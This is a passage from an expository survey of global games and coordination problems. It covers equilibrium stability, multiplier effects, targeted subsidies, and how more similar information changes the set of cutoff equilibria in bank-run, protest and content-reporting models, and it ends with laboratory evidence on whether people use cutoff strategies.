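The middle equilibrium is unstable, so it is a poor guide to what people would do. If the others use the cutoff 0.5 and acting suddenly costs 0.05, the best reply is about 0.68. Successive best replies keep climbing until they reach 3.11, moving away from −0.11 from the start. Vives and Vravosinos cite Federico Echenique's result that, in games of complements, an equilibrium is unstable if it moves continuously in the "wrong" direction as conditions change. When acting becomes more costly, successive best replies from any old equilibrium lead to a new one in which people act no more than before.

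Milgrom and Roberts prove that the largest and smallest equilibria always move in the expected direction, and that play ends up between them under a wide class of learning rules. These rules only require that players eventually choose strategies they can justify by what the others have recently done. Economists can therefore make predictions without picking an equilibrium by using the two extremes. Basak and colleagues do this to study changes in information, tracking the highest and lowest participation across all cutoff equilibria.

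At a cost of about 0.07, the lowest and middle cutoffs meet at −0.69, where a player still acts 86 percent of the time. If the cost rises any further, only the highest cutoff remains, at about 3.24, and players act less than 1 percent of the time. Successive replies that start from the former lowest cutoff then move all the way up to the highest one.

Removing the cost would not get the players acting again, because 2.75 is still an equilibrium at a cost of zero, and replies that start from 3.24 settle there. In this example the same numbers apply in the other direction, so only a subsidy of more than 0.07 would eliminate the highest cutoff and get people acting again. A temporary rise in cost can therefore have a permanent effect, which is harmful in version one and beneficial in version two.

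### How replies multiply a change

When the cost rose by 0.05, the lowest cutoff rose by 0.51, from −1.75 to −1.24. If the others had kept their cutoffs at −1.75, a player would have raised hers only to −1.52, a change of 0.23. But the others face the same cost and raise their cutoffs too, so she raises hers further, to −1.41, then −1.35, and so on to −1.24. The total change is about 2.2 times the initial one.

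*Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change* (Szkup, 2020) shows that this split works for every parameter of a large class of games with a unique equilibrium, in which a regime falls if enough people attack it. The change in the critical strength of the regime equals a direct effect, which holds everybody's beliefs about that critical strength fixed, times a multiplier, which captures the adjustment of beliefs. The multiplier is always above 1 and is the same whichever parameter changes. So the direct effect is enough to tell whether a policy makes an attack more or less likely, and to compare two policies.

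We can do the same calculation for the running example, with b = 1 and a flat prior. The equilibrium cutoff is b/2 + c, so a cost of 0.01 always raises it by 0.01. The noise determines how this increase divides between the two parts.

| Noise | Change if the others keep their cutoff | Multiplier | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0064 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.0026 | 3.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 29 | 0.01 |

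When signals are precise, a player responds to a cost mainly because she expects everyone else to respond. If the others kept their cutoff at 0.5, a player with a signal slightly above it would be almost certain that most of them would act, and a small cost wouldn't change her decision. Szkup proves that, as the noise vanishes, the direct effect of the cost goes to zero and the multiplier goes to infinity, while their product stays finite.

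The multiplier is 1/(1 − s), where s is the slope of the best-reply function at the equilibrium. Szkup's result that it is above 1 depends on the equilibrium being unique. In the game with three cutoffs, the multiplier for small changes is about 1.8 at the two extreme cutoffs. At the middle one, where the slope is above 1, it is about −3, so that cutoff moves in the opposite direction to the direct effect. Under substitutes, the slope is negative and the multiplier is between 0 and 1, so replies dampen a change. With b = −0.15 and noise of 0.1, a cost of 0.01 would raise a player's cutoff by 0.017 if the others kept theirs, but the others raise theirs too, so the total change is only 0.01.

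### Costs that depend on what the others do

The cost c is fixed, but many costs of acting depend on whether enough others join. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) model a coup that succeeds if the share of people joining is at least the strength of the regime. Participants gain B if it succeeds and lose 1 if it fails. As the noise vanishes, the coup succeeds when the regime's strength is at most B/(1 + B). If B = 1, this threshold is one half. If the loss from failure doubles relative to the benefit, the threshold falls to one third, and coups no longer succeed against regimes with a strength between one third and one half.

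Baker and colleagues turn this formula into a statistical model for data on coups by country and year. Attempts have become rarer over time, while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. Either stronger regimes or smaller rewards could explain the decline, and the model separates the two by letting some country characteristics affect the regime's strength and others affect the benefit of overthrowing it. To do this, it assumes that an attempt takes place whenever the average benefit is positive. A regime's strength then has no effect on whether anybody tries, which is hard to believe when plotters know that the army is loyal.

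*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, by Cashman (2026), compares a cost that people always bear with one that they bear only if too few others join. People with a controversial view can speak openly and risk retaliation, which is worse in a small group than in a large one, or they can sign a letter that stays secret unless enough people sign it. A committed core takes part in either case, and θ measures how favorable the conditions are. In Cashman's example, people speak openly when θ is above 0.643 but sign the letter when it is above 0.618. The letter attracts more people, even though signing has a cost of 0.02 that speaking openly does not, because signers remain anonymous if too few people sign.

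Signing costs matter more than their size suggests, because people incur them even if the letter is never published. At θ = 0.643, a person who considers every level of participation equally likely thinks the letter has a one-half chance of reaching its threshold, so a signing cost of 0.02 requires an extra benefit of 0.04 from a published letter. The letter's advantage over open speech disappears at a signing cost of about 0.029. At a signing cost of 0.04, Cashman's formula would put the cutoff at about 0.67, and the letter would do worse than open speech.

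### Whose incentives matter most

If players differ, a subsidy has a larger effect on the outcome when some of them receive it than when others do. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, study a project that succeeds if total investment reaches 1 − θ. Groups of investors differ in their cost, in their benefit from success and in their influence, which is how much one member's investment adds to the total. As the noise vanishes, all groups invest when θ is above the same value:

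θ* = the sum over groups of size × influence × cost / benefit.

Suppose that two groups are equally large and influential, and that investing costs everybody 1. Success is worth 2 to each member of the first group and 4 to each member of the second, so θ* is 0.375. A subsidy of 0.2 per investor in the first group lowers θ* to 0.325. The same subsidy for the second group lowers it only to 0.35.

An investor at her cutoff must think the chance of success equals her cost divided by her benefit, which is 0.5 in one group and 0.25 in the other. The subsidy lowers these required chances to 0.4 and 0.2. Sákovics and Steiner prove that the beliefs about total investment of investors at their cutoffs are uniform on average when each group is weighted by its size and influence. This generalizes the uniform belief of the symmetric game. If one group needs a lower chance of success to invest, the project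 can therefore succeed at a lower θ.

A planner who wants to reach a given θ* at the lowest cost should thus subsidize people who have a lot of influence on others but care little about whether others invest. Those who care a lot will follow without a subsidy. The formula gives no reason to favor people who are already close to investing, and the size of a group and the precision of its signals don't matter either. In Sákovics and Steiner's example, shopping mall owners give large rent discounts to department stores, which attract customers for all the other shops but depend little on them.

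*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) concludes instead that the best scheme gives everybody a partial subsidy. In version one, this scheme pays each player b/2, which moves the cutoff to 0. Heijmans attributes the difference to the planner having to announce the subsidies before knowing which outcome is efficient.

The difference also depends on how precisely the players must hit the target. Heijmans derives the subsidies by requiring every player to use the target as a cutoff even while signals are noisy. With a target of 0 and two players whose interaction terms b are 1 and 3, this requires subsidies of 0.5 and 1.5. If their cutoffs only had to approach 0 as the noise vanishes, a subsidy of 1 to the player with the smaller b would be enough. She would act on every signal above 0 whatever the other player did, and he would follow because he could be almost sure that she would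 act. This costs half as much and agrees with Sákovics and Steiner's advice to pay the player who cares less about what the other does.

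## What does more similar information do to the set of cutoff equilibria?

Subsidies and costs move equilibria by changing the payoff from acting. A change in what players know about each other can also move equilibria, even if each player's own estimate of θ stays the same. After the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, many people blamed Twitter, where depositors were reading the same news about the bank. Basak and colleagues study the bank run with two depositors, where θ is −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 and the gain from staying is θ − (1 − A). They show that more correlated signals can shrink the largest possible run.

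### The bank-run puzzle

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the middle state has probability 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. In the outer states, both depositors see θ correctly. In the middle state, each depositor sees −0.5 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 1.5 with probability 0.4.

A depositor who sees 1.5 expects θ to be about 1.06, so she stays whatever the other depositor does. One who sees −0.5 expects θ to be about −0.21, so she runs whatever the other does. A depositor who sees 0.5 knows that θ is 0.5, because the other states never produce this signal. She stays if she thinks the other depositor runs with probability at most one half.

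The largest possible run occurs in the equilibrium where depositors stay only if they see 1.5, and the smallest in the one where they run only if they see −0.5. Whether each equilibrium exists depends on what a depositor with the signal 0.5 believes about the other depositor's signal. The table gives these beliefs for three ways the two signals can be related in the middle state.

| Signals in the middle state | Correlation | Other sees −0.5 | Other sees 0.5 | Other sees 1.5 | Gain from staying if the other stays only at 1.5 | Gain from staying if the other stays at 0.5 and 1.5 |
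|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Fewer opposite extremes | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Identical one time in four | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.35 |

In the first row, both equilibria exist. The second row changes the signals in the way Basak and colleagues describe. Pairs of −0.5 and 1.5 become less likely, and pairs of 0.5 and either extreme become more likely. To keep each depositor's own signal as likely as before, the pair in which both see 0.5 must then become less likely. The correlation rises, but a depositor who sees 0.5 now thinks the other has probably seen 1.5 and will stay, so she stays too. The equilibrium with the largest run disappears, and the expected number of depositors who run in the worst equilibrium falls from 1.1 to 0.7.

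The supermodular order, which economists often use to compare how closely random variables move together, also ranks the second row above the first. It depends on how often the two signals are high together or low together, whereas a depositor cares about the probability of the other's signal given her own.

The size of the effect depends on how often the signals disagree. In the earlier version of this bank run, where signals were right nine times in ten, the probability of signals at opposite extremes was only 0.005 in the middle state. Moving that probability elsewhere would hardly change anybody's beliefs.

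Something similar happens with normal signals in the game with three cutoffs (b = 1, y = 0.5, τ0 = 4, τ = 1) if the two players' errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent. Each player learns as much about θ as before, so a player who sees 2.75 still expects θ to be 0.95. But the probability she gives to the other player having a lower signal falls from 0.95 to 0.84, since he may share her error. She now gains about 0.11 by acting, so 2.75 is no longer an equilibrium cutoff. The cutoff of −1.75 disappears for the same reason, and only 0.5 remains.

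### Concentration along the diagonal

The third row of the table is closer to what people mean by similar information. One time in four, both depositors see the same signal, perhaps because an algorithm shows them the same video. Otherwise, their signals are independent. A depositor who sees 0.5 is more confident than in the first row that the other has seen 0.5 too, which makes both equilibria more robust.

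Basak and colleagues build their measure of similarity on such beliefs. Let F and G be two joint distributions of the players' signals, with finitely many possible signals. Write F_s(K) for the probability that a player who has seen s gives to another player's signal being in the set K. F has a higher "concentration along the diagonal" than G if each player's own signal has the same distribution under both and, for every signal s,

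F_s(s) ≥ G_s(s), and F_s(s′) ≤ G_s(s′) for every other signal s′.

Whatever signal s a player has seen, she thinks it more likely under F than under G that another player has also seen s, and no more likely that he has seen any particular different signal. Equivalently, F_s(K) ≥ G_s(K) for every set K that contains s.

The order is a strict test of similarity. Suppose signals run from 1 to 4, and a player who has seen 2 becomes more likely to face an opponent who has seen 3 and less likely to face one who has seen 4. The players' signals are now closer together, but the order can't rank the two distributions because 3 is still a different signal from 2.

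The weaker order, called contour-set concentration, allows for such changes. It applies when signals can be ranked, and requires only that

- F_s(signals at or above t) ≥ G_s(signals at or above t) for every t ≤ s;
- F_s(signals at or below t) ≥ G_s(signals at or below t) for every t ≥ s.

Basak and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to F_s(K) ≥ G_s(K) for every interval K that contains s. For example, a player who sees the signal 2 must be at least as confident under F as under G that another player's signal is at least 2, at most 2, at most 3, or between 2 and 3.

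The second row of the bank-run table fails even the weaker test. A depositor who sees 0.5 assigns probability 0.45 to the other's signal being at or below 0.5, down from 0.60. The normal example also fails it, because a player who sees 2.75 becomes less confident that the other's signal is at or below 2.75.

### Why the set of cutoff equilibria grows

For common values, Basak and colleagues consider games in which the gain from acting is

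a(θ) + b(θ)h(A),

where b(θ) is never negative and h is an increasing function whose graph is a straight line. The running example is the case in which h(A) = A, b(θ) is the constant b and a(θ) = θ − b. They prove that if signals become more similar in the weaker sense in each state θ, every cutoff equilibrium remains an equilibrium, and new ones may appear.

Suppose everybody uses the cutoff k, and this is an equilibrium under the old signals G. The new signals F leave each player's belief about θ unchanged, because her own signal is as informative as before, so the expected value of a(θ) is also unchanged. Only her beliefs about the others can change her gain. For a player with signal s, the change is proportional to the expected value, over the states she considers possible, of

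b(θ) × [probability under F that another player's signal is at least k − the same probability under G].

If a player's signal s is at or above the cutoff k, more similar information makes another player at least as likely, in every state, to have a signal at or above k too. Her gain from acting therefore can't fall, and she still acts. If s is below k, the others are at least as likely as before to stay out, so her gain can't rise and she still stays out. The cutoff k therefore remains an equilibrium.

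The theorem covers finitely many signals, but the same effect is easy to see in the investment game with two players, a flat prior and normal noise. With independent noise, 0.5 is the only equilibrium cutoff. Now suppose that with probability ε both players see exactly the same signal. At a common cutoff k, a player just above it thinks the other stays out with probability (1 − ε)/2, and a player just below it thinks he stays out with probability (1 + ε)/2. The first must want to act and the second must not, so k is an equilibrium whenever

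(1 − ε)/2 ≤ k ≤ (1 + ε)/2.

If ε = 0.1, every cutoff from 0.45 to 0.55 is an equilibrium. If ε = 1, every cutoff from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium, as in the game where θ is public. These ranges don't depend on the size of the noise. Even a small chance that players see exactly the same signal brings back some of the equilibria that private signals had removed.

Morris and Shin's rank beliefs help explain the contrast with the normal example. Correlated normal errors move the rank belief of a player with an extreme signal towards one half, which removes equilibria. Identical signals instead give a player reason to think that the other player is on the same side of any cutoff.

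Public news also makes it easier for players to predict each other, but unlike more similar information, it changes their beliefs about θ too, as in the results on the precision of the prior. Basak and colleagues connect similarity to common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge in which everybody believes something with probability at least p, everybody believes with probability at least p that the others do, and so on. More similar information enlarges the set of signals at which players have a common p-belief about θ, for every p.

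More similar information also weakens iterated deletion. In the private-value investment game, Basak and colleagues prove that any action that survives deletion at some signal still survives when information becomes more similar in the strict sense.

### When the converse holds

The theorem is more interesting because, with private values, concentration along the diagonal is the only measure of similarity that has this effect in general. Basak and colleagues prove that F is more concentrated than G if and only if, in every game of complements with a linear h, every symmetric pure equilibrium under G is also one under F. This includes equilibria with several switches, like the one at −5, 0 and 5.

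To see why, suppose F is not more concentrated than G. Then there is some signal s and some set K containing s such that a player who sees s is less confident under F than under G that another player's signal is also in K. We can choose payoffs so that acting is dominated outside K, a player with signal s is indifferent when everyone else acts on K, and players with other signals in K strictly prefer to act. Acting on K is then an equilibrium under G. It is not an equilibrium under F, because the player with signal s expects fewer others to act and so prefers not to act herself.

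This construction sets a separate payoff for each signal, which is impossible with a common value because payoffs then depend only on θ. Basak and colleagues therefore also assume that the posteriors after the different signals are affinely independent. This means that no posterior, written as a list of probabilities for the states, is a weighted sum of the others with weights (possibly negative) that add up to 1. Under this condition, the weaker order holds in each state where the signals have changed if and only if the set of cutoff equilibria expands in every common-value game of this class. The maximal participation across cutoff equilibria then rises and the minimal participation falls, or both stay the same.

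An example with two states and three signals shows what can go wrong without the condition. The middle signal's posterior is then a weighted average of the other two, so for any a(θ), the expected value at the middle signal lies between the expected values at the lowest and highest signals. Suppose players act on the middle and highest signals, and the player with the highest signal becomes less confident about the other players. The proof would need a game in which she is the marginal player and has less reason to act on her own account than a player with the middle signal. No a(θ) can satisfy this while also giving the player with the lowest signal the least reason of all.

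In the three-state bank run, the posteriors are affinely independent. Affine independence requires at least as many states as signals, which is restrictive when θ takes few values. Basak and colleagues think a weaker condition might be enough.

If b doesn't depend on θ, as in the running example, the signals need to become more similar only on average over the states, not in each one. But in many coordination problems b varies with θ, and then an increase in similarity in one state can't make up for a decrease in another.

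### Projects that need a minimum number of players

The requirement that h be linear matters more in practice because it excludes payoffs that jump at a critical share. Basak and colleagues compare their order with others using an example from Margaret Meyer and Bruno Strulovici, which also shows why such jumps are a problem. In it, three players each see a good or a bad signal, and each signal is good with probability one half.

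| Signals | Distribution F | Distribution G |
|---|---|---|
| All three bad | 1/3 | 0 |
| Exactly one good | 0 | 3/4 |
| Exactly two good | 1/2 | 0 |
| All three good | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Signals are more similar under F than under G in the strict sense. A player with a good signal thinks any other player has a good signal with probability 2/3 under F and 1/2 under G. If players act only on good signals, she expects 1.33 others to act under F and one under G, so she has more reason to act under F if her gain from acting rises linearly with the number of others who act.

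If the project succeeds only when all three act, she needs both of the others to act. The probability that both have good signals is 1/3 under F and 1/2 under G, so she has less reason to act under F. To cover such payoffs, Basak and colleagues define a stronger order. It requires that, for every number n, a player whose signal is in a given set find it more likely under the more similar information that at least n others also have signals in that set. For private values, they prove that this stronger order holds if and only if the set of symmetric equilibria expands in every game of complements, whatever the shape of h. With two players the two orders are the same, because there is only one other player.

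Similarity can also be hard to judge when information arrives in stages. Basak and colleagues discuss a model by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna in which two players each receive a good or a bad signal in each of two periods, and then decide whether to invest. A good signal proves that the state is good. For some parameters, there is an equilibrium in which players invest after at least one good signal. If the signals within each period become more similar, the only remaining equilibrium is one in which nobody invests.

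For example, suppose signals in the good state are good with probability 0.8. In that state, a player who has seen one good and one bad signal thinks that the other has seen two bad ones with probability 0.04 if signals are independent. If the two players' signals are identical one time in five in each period, the probability rises to about 0.058, because her bad signal raises the chance that the other's signal in that period was bad by more than her good signal lowers it in the other period. Similarity within each period doesn't make the two-period record more similar, and players base their decisions on the record.

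### When the interaction is negative

The proof depends on b being positive or zero. If b is negative, greater similarity lowers the gain of a player who acts, because she expects more of the others to act, and raises the gain of a player who stays out, so equilibria become harder to sustain. Basak and colleagues prove for private values that more concentrated signals shrink the set of symmetric pure equilibria in congestion games, and that only more concentrated signals do so in every such game with a linear h.

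The road game with b = −0.15 and noise of 0.1 is a common-value example of the same effect. With a flat prior and independent noise, it has a symmetric equilibrium with a cutoff of −0.075. Now suppose the two drivers see the same signal one time in ten. A driver just above the cutoff thinks the other stays at home with probability 0.45, so her gain from driving is −0.0075. Just below the cutoff, that probability is 0.55 and the gain is 0.0075. In both cases she wants to do the opposite of what the rule prescribes. No other common cutoff is an equilibrium, and this holds for any positive chance of identical signals.

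| Two players, flat prior | Independent signals | Identical signals one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.5 only | every cutoff from 0.45 to 0.55 |
| b = −0.15, noise 0.1 | −0.075 only | no symmetric cutoff |

### What a bank regulator would want

A larger set of equilibria contains worse outcomes as well as better ones. According to Basak and colleagues, a regulator should want depositors' information to be less similar if it expects them to play the worst equilibrium, and more similar if it expects them to play the best.

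In the second row of the bank-run table, the largest run is impossible because a depositor who sees 0.5 thinks the other stays with probability 0.55. If the two depositors also saw identical signals one time in five in the middle state, this probability would fall to 0.44 and her gain from staying from 0.05 to −0.06. The largest run would then be an equilibrium again, and the expected number of depositors who run in the worst case would rise from 0.7 to 1.1.

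If −0.5 and 1.5 swap roles in the same example, a depositor who sees 0.5 thinks the other has seen −0.5 with probability 0.55. She would lose 0.05 by staying even if the other also stayed after seeing 0.5, so the equilibrium with the smallest run doesn't exist. If signals were identical one time in five, that probability would fall to 0.44 and the equilibrium would exist. The expected number of runners in the best equilibrium would then fall from 1.3 to 0.9.

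The theory therefore supports only part of the story about Silicon Valley Bank. Similar information can make a larger run possible, but it can also help depositors stay calm together. The outcome depends on which equilibrium they play, and the measure of similarity does not affect that choice.

### Protests in which people would rather stay home

Protesters need each other, but because everybody benefits from a successful protest, each would also prefer to leave the protesting to others. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2024), in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, study the effect of more similar information when people have both motives.

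Their opening example has two people, Abe and Bob, who each decide whether to work on a project. It is of high quality (θ = 1) or mediocre (θ = 0) with equal probability. If both work, they finish it. If only one works, they finish it with probability q. Finishing a high-quality project gives each of them 1, even if he did nothing, and working costs c. On a high-quality project, the gain from working is 1 − q − c if the other works and q − c if he doesn't, so the interaction term is

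b = 1 − 2q.

If q is below one half, the project is hard and the two players' efforts are complements. If q is above one half, one person can probably complete it alone, and their efforts are substitutes.

Suppose c = 0.5 and a high-quality project produces a good signal with probability 0.4, while a mediocre one never does. A player with a good signal knows that θ is 1. If signals are independent, he thinks the other player has a good signal with probability 0.4. If they are identical half the time and independent otherwise, the probability is 0.7. The table shows his gain from working when the other player works only after a good signal.

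| | Independent signals | Identical half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hard project (q = 0.2, b = 0.6) | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Easy project (q = 0.8, b = −0.6) | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Working when the signal is good is an equilibrium only for the easy project if signals are independent, and only for the hard project if they are more similar.

The main model replaces Abe and Bob with two groups of uncertain size. Everybody in a group sees the same signal, and the regime falls if enough people protest. Everyone benefits if it falls, so a person's protest matters to her only if it changes the outcome. Basak and colleagues compare the probability that her protest is decisive when both groups protest with the probability when only her own group does. If it is higher when both protest, making the two groups' signals more similar increases the largest participation possible in any equilibrium. This theorem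 doesn't assume cutoff strategies.

If the first probability is lower, more similar signals can reduce the largest participation, but the theorem needs an extra condition. Every strategy with more participation than the current maximum must already fail to be an equilibrium for a reason that greater similarity strengthens. This condition holds, for example, if people already protest at every signal at which they would protest if they were sure that only their own group would turn out. If the condition does not hold, an equilibrium with higher participation might appear.

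When group sizes follow a Poisson distribution with mean N and the number of protesters needed is fixed, more similar information helps if the regime can withstand more than N/ln 2 protesters, or about 1.44N. With two groups of 1,000 people on average, this dividing line is about 1,443 protesters, or 72 percent of the expected population.

Higher participation does not necessarily make success more likely. Making the groups' signals more similar makes it more likely that both groups turn out, but also that neither does. In the Poisson case with symmetric strategies, Basak and colleagues prove that greater similarity never lowers the highest equilibrium probability of success when the regime is above the dividing line and, again under an extra condition, never raises it when the regime is below the line.

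They conclude that powerful governments gain the most from restricting the press, while weaker ones may face larger protests if they do so. This treats censorship as a way of making people's information less similar without changing what each of them knows. Real censors also try to hide bad news, so the result describes only one effect of censorship. The effects reverse if information becomes more similar only when the regime is good and overthrowing it would do harm. Participation then falls against strong regimes and rises against weak ones.

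The same reasoning applies to a committee whose members each lose something by voting for an unpopular measure. If the measure needs a unanimous vote, more similar information gives members more reason to vote for it, because each vote matters only if all the others are also in favor. If one vote is enough, more similar information gives them less reason to vote for it, and a more diverse committee does better. The published version, *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026), adds an application to public goods, to which a more diverse community may contribute more.

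### An experiment on reporting harmful content

*Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action* (Khanna and Xia, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment designed to test this theory. Each participant belongs to a group and sees an algorithm's signal about whether a piece of online content is likely to be harmful. She can report it at a cost. If enough members report it, the content is removed, and removing harmful content benefits the whole group.

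Between sessions, Khanna and Xia varied the number of reports needed, using a low, a medium and a high threshold. Within each session, they varied how likely group members were to receive the same signal, while keeping each signal equally accurate. Before choosing, participants stated their beliefs about the others' reporting and were paid for accuracy. Khanna and Xia planned to run twelve sessions, four for each threshold, with 576 participants in total.

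*Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action* (2026) finds that more similar information lowered reporting by 17 percentage points under the easy threshold and raised it by 34 points under the demanding one. Both effects are in the direction Basak and colleagues predict. Since similarity varied within sessions, differences between groups of participants can't easily explain either effect. The comparison between thresholds is less secure because it rests on only a few sessions for each.

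The stated beliefs fit the theory less well. Participants' decisions followed how likely they thought their report was to decide the outcome, as the theory assumes, but they overestimated this probability at every threshold. Their beliefs responded to similarity in the same way as the true probability only at intermediate thresholds. At easy thresholds, they failed to recognize when their reports mattered, and at nearly unanimous ones they thought they had influence that they didn't have.

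These mistakes lowered welfare under both the easy thresholds and the nearly unanimous ones. More reporting led to more successful removals and higher welfare only where beliefs and true influence moved together.

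## Do people play cutoff strategies in experiments?

The content-moderation experiment compared how often people reported under different conditions. Other experiments give each participant many decisions at different signals, so the experimenters can check whether her choices fit a cutoff strategy.

The best-known test is Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels's *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), covers 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In each session, 15 people chose between a safe payoff of 20 or 50 points and a risky action, which paid θ points if enough of them took it and nothing otherwise. Every θ from 10 to 90 was equally likely, and the number of people needed fell as θ rose. The harder version required all 15 people at θ = 20 and five at θ = 60, while the easier version required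 nine at θ = 20 and three at θ = 60.

In about half of the sessions, everybody saw θ. In the rest, each participant saw a private signal within 10 points of it. Participants made ten decisions per round for 16 rounds, and after each round they learned θ and how many people had acted. The safe payoff changed after the eighth round.

A participant's ten choices fit a cutoff if the highest number at which she played safe is below the lowest number at which she acted. On average, 92 percent of participants' sets of ten choices passed this test and contained no dominated choices. This share was the same with public and private information. About 11 of the 15 people passed in the first round, and at least 13 passed in the last four rounds. Someone who tossed a coin for each choice would fit a cutoff only about once in a hundred rounds.

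Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, found much the same with two players. Their 202 students in New York each played 50 rounds with the same partner. Acting cost 18 and paid θ if both players acted. A lone player received θ only if it was at least 100, and acting was never profitable if θ was negative. The interaction term was therefore θ when θ was between 0 and 100. The prior had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0, 1, 10 or 20, depending on the session. In the last 25 rounds, 93 percent of participants with noisy signals used a cutoff, under a more lenient test that allows up to three choices that don't fit.

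### Observed and predicted cutoffs

Each row of the table is one version of the 15-person game. The efficient cutoff equals the safe payoff, because everyone gains if all act whenever θ is above the safe payoff.

| Safe payoff, version | Efficient cutoff | Equilibrium cutoff, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, public θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, easier | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
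| 20, harder | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50, easier | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50, harder | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

With private signals, the equilibrium predicts the average cutoff well when the safe payoff is 20. When it is 50, people act on clearly lower signals than the theory predicts. (Only two sessions stand behind each of the "easier" figures.)

With public θ, the theory allows any cutoff from the safe payoff up to about 75, and even strategies without a cutoff. Yet each group quickly settled on one cutoff and kept it. In 24 of 26 cases, a single value of θ separated all failed attacks from all successful ones. Cutoffs varied no more from group to group than with private signals. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that public information doesn't make attacks less predictable, though it does make them more common, because the value of θ above which attacks succeed was about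 2.5 points lower.

People don't always coordinate efficiently, even when payoffs are public. Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2025), in *When less information is good enough*, describe the evidence from stag hunts as mixed. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with a new one. They found that people choose the stag more often when it is risk dominant, but that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to choose it.

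Szkup and Trevino's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. In their game, when θ is public, the efficient cutoff is 18 and the risk-dominant cutoff is 36.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Equilibrium cutoff | Observed | Observed when participants also stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (public θ) | several | 22.1 | not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
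| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

The equilibrium cutoff falls as the noise increases, because players with poor signals should rely more on the prior mean of 50, which is far above the cost of 18. The participants instead used higher cutoffs when signals were noisy. When signals were precise, their cutoffs moved towards the efficient one instead of the risk-dominant one. When θ was public, more than three quarters of them used the efficient cutoff.

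### Cutoffs without equilibrium reasoning

People can use cutoffs without working out an equilibrium. In the 15-person game, a higher θ means both a larger prize and a lower hurdle, so a cutoff is the best reply even to people who choose at random.

Many of Heinemann and colleagues' participants wrote afterwards that they acted whenever the number on the screen exceeded the safe payoff by some margin, such as 10 or 20, which they adjusted with experience. Groups that began with a safe payoff of 50 learned that a small margin was enough, because few people have to act at such high values of θ. When the safe payoff then dropped to 20, their cutoffs were about 5 points lower than those of groups that had started with 20, even though the equilibrium cutoff with private signals doesn't depend on which game people played first.

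Heinemann and colleagues also computed the best cutoff for a player who believes that each other player acts with probability two thirds, whatever θ is. For the four versions in the table, this cutoff is 23.5, 40, 50 and 52. These values are closer to the observed cutoffs with public θ than the predictions of any equilibrium theory they tested. They note that they chose two thirds after seeing the data. But this belief can't be correct if the others use cutoffs, because then almost nobody acts when θ is low and almost everybody acts when θ is high. So a good fit between people's choices and a cutoff is weak evidence that they hold equilibrium beliefs.

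In a later experiment with games that people played only once, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) found that overall behavior was fairly predictable even though no Nash equilibrium described it.

### Beliefs about the other player

To find out why cutoffs moved in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction, Szkup and Trevino asked 58 of their participants for their best guess of θ and for the probability that their partner had acted, and paid them for accuracy.

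Participants guessed θ well. With noise of 1 or 10, they gave their own signal almost exactly the weight that Bayes's rule requires. With noise of 20, they gave it somewhat too much weight, 0.93 on average instead of 0.86. Even if they had ignored the prior completely, that would not explain the results, because the equilibrium cutoff would still fall with the noise.

Beliefs about the partner differed more from the theory. Compared with equilibrium beliefs, participants were too optimistic that the partner would act when signals were precise and too pessimistic when signals were noisy, but their beliefs were not biased as forecasts of what partners did. For example, if a partner uses the equilibrium cutoff of 35 and the noise is 1, a player with a signal of 20 should be almost certain that the partner will stay out. Participants thought it quite likely that the partner would act, and partners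 did act at such signals.

Szkup and Trevino conclude that people confuse two kinds of uncertainty, and become less sure of the other player when they are less sure of θ. They compared this explanation with several others:

- Risk aversion would have to change sign, with participants seeking risk when signals are precise and avoiding it when they are noisy.
- Random mistakes in choosing an action could account for the cutoff with precise signals, but not for the other two.
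- Limited depth of reasoning fits only if even the people who don't think strategically change their behavior with the precision of the signals.

The evidence from stated beliefs has two weaknesses. Participants stated their beliefs about the partner after choosing, so some may have reported whatever justified their choice. Asking about beliefs also seems to have changed behavior, since the cutoff with noise of 1 was 27.6 without the questions and 19.2 with them.

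A newer experiment also suggests that the difficulty lies in thinking about others. In *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025), people chose and used information in a simple game and in a matching task without another player. They relied too much on their private information in the game but not in the matching task.

### Learning from experience

Iterated deletion asks people to reason through many steps, but they might reach the same result by trial and error. Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) tested this in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*. They drew new pairs from groups of eight in each of 50 rounds. Acting paid 80 if both players acted and nothing otherwise, while staying out paid between 50 and 90, so the gain from acting was θ − 80(1 − A), with θ equal to −10, 0, 10, 20 or 30. Each player received one of five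 signals of θ.

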